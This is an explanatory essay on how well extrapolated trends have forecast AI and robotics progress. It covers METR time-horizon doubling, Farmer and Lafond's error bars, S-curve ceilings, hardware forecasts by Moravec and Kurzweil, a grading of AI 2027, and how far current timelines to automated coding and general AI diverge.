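Self-driving cars went through this long period of removing rare errors. In 2007, six driverless cars finished a 60-mile race through a mock town in California, and Google began its own project two years later. That project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix only in 2020. *Understanding Robots* puts the time from promising demonstrations to mid-scale service at 15 years, and says robots could plausibly take as long.

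Robots are easier to develop than self-driving cars in some ways and harder in others. A car that makes a mistake at speed can kill someone, while a robot that drops a towel can pick it up again, so robots could start work in places where mistakes do little harm. A robot strong enough for heavy work can injure people nearby, though, so it would need much of the same caution as a car. Robots have to handle objects, while cars have to avoid them, and kitchens lack the lanes, signs and rules that roads have. Carmakers could also collect data from ordinary drivers.

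### How soon general-purpose robots might arrive

Newman warns against judging progress by videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid what the robot cannot do. He lists problems a robot would have to solve together, including handling floppy materials, finding objects in clutter, changing a plan when a bolt sticks, and knowing how a particular household likes things done. Understanding AI's robotics series, co-written by Timothy B. Lee, predicts that the remaining problems will take many years, and perhaps decades, to solve. It also questions whether companies can fully separate planning from movement, because people often change their plans when they learn something partway through a task. A roboticist told ChinaTalk that even a perfect general robot brain would be only about 20% of the way to a real impact.

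Optimists think robotics will repeat the history of language models. Kyle Vedder, a robotics researcher, predicts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation will replace most of today's specialised methods. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told the Hindustan Times that once robots can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, existing AI can link them into complex jobs. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself.

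Gajewski's argument depends on the part of robotics that has improved least reliably. Language models have made planning much better, but they are too slow to catch a slipping glass and too large to run on board a robot. One solution is to have a language model supervise a small, fast policy. Anthropic found that its earlier models ruined most of the policy's work when they supervised it. Its best models recovered most of that loss and helped with tasks the policy could not do alone, but on other tasks the policy still did better without supervision.

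Holson's challenges have given both sides evidence. Physical Intelligence completed most of the first set far sooner than he expected. In January 2026 he published a harder set, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no company that had announced a solution to any of the new challenges.

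## How well extrapolated trends have predicted AI and robots

Forecasters who extended past trends have predicted the price of computing power better than what AI and robots would be able to do. Robots arrived later than many of them expected, while language models passed some tests years earlier than experts had forecast. These errors are partly due to short records. Chips have a history of six decades, but METR's time-horizon trend goes back only to 2019, and the choice of starting year changes a two-year forecast about sixfold.

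### Putting error bars on a trend

A straight line through past data on a logarithmic scale gives one figure for each future year, but no indication of how wrong that figure might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the likely error by treating the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, and μ is the drift, or average yearly change. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the random shock n(t) and measures the typical size of a shock. In a random walk, a bad year permanently affects later costs, which it would not do if costs followed a fixed line. Later shocks add to that effect, so uncertainty grows with every year of the forecast.

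A forecaster with m past steps estimates the drift as (y(t) − y(t−m))/m, which depends only on the first and last points. Extending that drift τ years ahead gives a forecast with the following error:

variance of the error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which makes the forecast less accurate every year. The second term becomes larger than the first once the forecast covers more years than the historical record.

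In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year (μ = −0.50), with a volatility of 0.24. The table uses these values. If the formula is right, the actual cost has about a two-in-three chance of being within the given factor of the forecast.

| Years ahead | Record of 5 steps | Record of 37 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| 5 | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| 10 | 3.7× | 2.4× |
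| 20 | 11× | 3.8× |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer. They pretended to be in a past year, fitted the model to the previous six years of costs, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years each tended to come in runs. A version of the model that included this correlation fitted the errors well. Over the longest spans, real progress was slightly slower than forecast.

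The fastest-improving technologies were also the hardest to predict, with volatility almost proportional to the rate of improvement. AI may therefore be harder to predict than transistors were, since most measures of AI are improving faster than transistors did.

The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record. One of these was nuclear power, which became more expensive, but a forecaster in the 1970s could not have known to leave it out.

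### A seven-month or a four-month doubling

METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every four since 2023. Over two years, those rates give very different forecasts:

2^(24/7) ≈ 11

2^(24/4) = 64

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Two years later, the slower trend would reach about 130 hours, or three working weeks, and the faster one about 770 hours, or more than four working months. METR's alternative analyses of the data changed Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of 2.2 at most. But the choice of the trend's starting year changes the two-year forecast by a factor of 6 and a four-year forecast by a factor of 35.

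Farmer and Lafond's results support using the longer record. Their forecast errors shrank as they used more history, up to 16 steps, the most they could test properly with their data. But a longer record helps only if the drift stays the same. If reasoning models permanently changed the pace around 2024, the older data are misleading.

Their method can also put error bars on METR's trend. The horizons of six leading models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6, imply a doubling time of four and a half months and a volatility of about 0.8 a year. The central forecast is 39-fold growth over two years, with a two-in-three chance of growth between 9-fold and 180-fold. Both 11-fold and 64-fold are inside that range. The volatility estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only six points. Some of the volatility is error in measuring the horizons, which Nguyen and Fithian stress are statistical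 estimates.

### Why early growth does not reveal a ceiling

So far these calculations assume that exponential growth continues. Many technologies instead follow an S-curve, and Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why early data cannot show where one will level off. The most common S-curve is the logistic:

dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

Here y is performance, k is the initial growth rate, and L is the ceiling. While y is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential.

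| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Doublings left before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.3 |
| 50% (the bend) | 50% | 1 |

At a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10%, which nobody could detect in data as noisy as METR's. Other S-curves slow even later. Sandberg and colleagues describe one that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling. Before that point, nobody could tell a ceiling of ten from a ceiling of a million, even with unlimited, error-free data.

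People who fit S-curves to early data tend to predict that growth will slow soon. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production has kept rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide in total, but there had been at least ten times as many by September 2021. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that S-curve fits often underestimate the ceiling.

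Something similar happened with METR's data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to horizons up to November 2025 and found that its inflection point had passed on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point, and the best horizon at the time was about two hours, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, and Opus 4.6, released the same month, had a horizon of 12 hours.

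The S-curve had fitted the earlier data well, with a twelfth of the squared error of METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, because they had fitted their curve to the horizons and METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. They wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a firm forecast of their own. Although the bend they projected did not occur, there could still be a ceiling.

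Forecasters cannot tell from past growth where AI will level off. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that limits on compute, algorithms and data will make AI level off at around the sum of human knowledge. One commenter agreed that growth would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability. Forecasters need evidence about the limits themselves, such as how much useful training data remains, to choose between these views.

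### A steady trend made of S-curves

A trend can also continue long after each technology behind it has levelled off, as Kurzweil argued for computing hardware. If a new technology arrives every two years, and each follows an S-curve that eventually multiplies performance by ten, performance grows about 3.2-fold a year on average. On a logarithmic scale, the overlapping S-curves form a slightly wavy line that would look straight in noisy data.

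Ge and colleagues applied this idea to AI by treating the time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. Their fit put the first bend in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. Epoch AI's capabilities index was still rising at its usual pace in September 2026, but three months after the model's second bend is too soon to rule out a slowdown.

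They also proved that with a fixed number of S-curves, growth slows each time one levels off and stops after the last one does. The trend stays exponential only if new technologies keep arriving on time. Extending the AI trend therefore means predicting future inventions on the scale of the Transformer or reasoning models, even if the forecast doesn't mention them.

### Forecasts for hardware and robots

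Moravec's hardware forecasts turned out well, though the first was too cautious. A $700 graphics card reached 10 trillion operations per second in 2017, at least three years before he expected a $10,000 computer to do so. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a $2,000 card for home computers, passed 100 trillion in 2025, ahead of his later deadline of 2030.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 20,000 trillion calculations per second around 2023. The RTX 4090, which Nvidia released in 2022 for $1,599, does about 83 trillion at standard precision, so his forecast of computing power per dollar was about 400 times too high. The error in his doubling time is enough to explain the gap. Over 22 years, computing power per dollar grows about 4 million-fold if it doubles every year, but only about 7,500-fold at the 1.5-fold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

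Forecasts of what machines would do with this hardware were less accurate. In a 1999 article, "Rise of the Robots", Moravec predicted that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people that could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He thought they would need a few billion instructions per second. Desktop processors reached that speed in the early 2000s, but the robots he described had not arrived by 2010. He expected machines with human-level intelligence by 2040, and Kurzweil expects them by 2029, so neither forecast can be checked yet. In a 1999 book, Kurzweil also made many predictions for 2019. Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong judged more than half of them to be clearly false.

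Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, published "A Robot in Every Home" in January 2007. He compared robotics to the personal computer industry thirty years earlier and expected robots to become part of daily life almost everywhere. He gave no date and wrote that nobody could be certain it would happen, so his forecast is hard to grade. He cited a South Korean ministry that hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013. Companies have since sold tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners, but homes still have no general-purpose robots. Cheaper computers and sensors did not remove the rare errors that make these robots, like self-driving cars, hard to leave unsupervised.

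### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and develops into superintelligence by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared the scenario's figures and dates with what had happened and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

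That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% across individual predictions, but 7 of the 15 were about compute, so its preferred figure averages by category. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. By then it had dropped the older predictions about benchmarks and compute, so the rise does not necessarily mean progress sped up.

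Companies automated much of their coding in early 2026, as the scenario predicted. Its least accurate measured prediction was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey used to measure it. Contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals instead of three to nine. AI companies' revenue grew faster than in the scenario, as one of the graders noted in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

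Other scorecards are mixed too. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts made between 2018 and 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, four as undecided and one as wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fall far behind. These hit rates are hard to interpret because an easy prediction counts as much as a bold one, and forecasters tend to grade their own work generously.

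### Forecasts that were too cautious

Expert panels have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score AI would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected about 13%, and the best score was 50%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

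One wrong trend can spoil an otherwise careful forecast. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when advanced AI would arrive by extrapolating trends in hardware, spending and software. In a retrospective quoted in a reader comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander found that she was close on hardware and spending but assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes software 3.7 times as efficient and the second 243 times. She had relied mainly on the AlexNet study of image recognition, an easier problem where researchers had already found most of the large gains.

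More recently, a METR researcher who knew the time-horizon trend well forecast too little progress. In January 2026, the researcher predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would most likely be between 15 and 40 hours, with a central estimate of 24. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, so the forecast already allowed for some acceleration. In February, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), the researcher called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

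That post also gives a reason horizons might start to grow faster than any past trend. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one small error, but a project that takes months usually consists of many shorter tasks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects among themselves, they might be able to work on projects of almost any length. The researcher doubts that this would fully work, because whoever divides up a project needs to understand all of it.

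### How far current forecasts diverge

The AI Futures Project now forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028 over about three months.

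By August, the group's preferred method was to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If u is the speed-up, the method assumes that u − 1, the gain over working without AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a u of 20:

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This gives a date in spring 2028. The table shows what happens when one of his inputs changes.

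| Change | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Automated coder corresponds to 32×, not 20× | 25 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 |
| Speed-up today is 1.2×, not 2× | 33 |
| Speed-up today is 1.04×, not 2× | 44 |

The last two values come from the range METR found in a study of programmers, although METR thought its results were too low. The date therefore shifts by almost two years depending on how much AI is assumed to help today.

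Forecasts based on revenue and on time horizons gave similar dates, and the AI Futures Project took this as encouraging. But all three methods rely on the same model of how fast effective compute will grow, so an error in that model would affect all of them. Methods can also agree and still be wrong, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* found for Moore's law and Wright's law.

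Other forecasters expect much slower progress. The table includes forecasts from the online forecasting site Metaculus and from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
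| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 |

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. An automated coder only has to write software, while the institute's definition requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's two dates also apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

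The forecasters also disagree about how far to trust the trends. Brendan Halstead, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the group's model, then lowered it to 60% to allow for problems the model leaves out. The group's forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as they technically can, without government limits or deliberate pauses.
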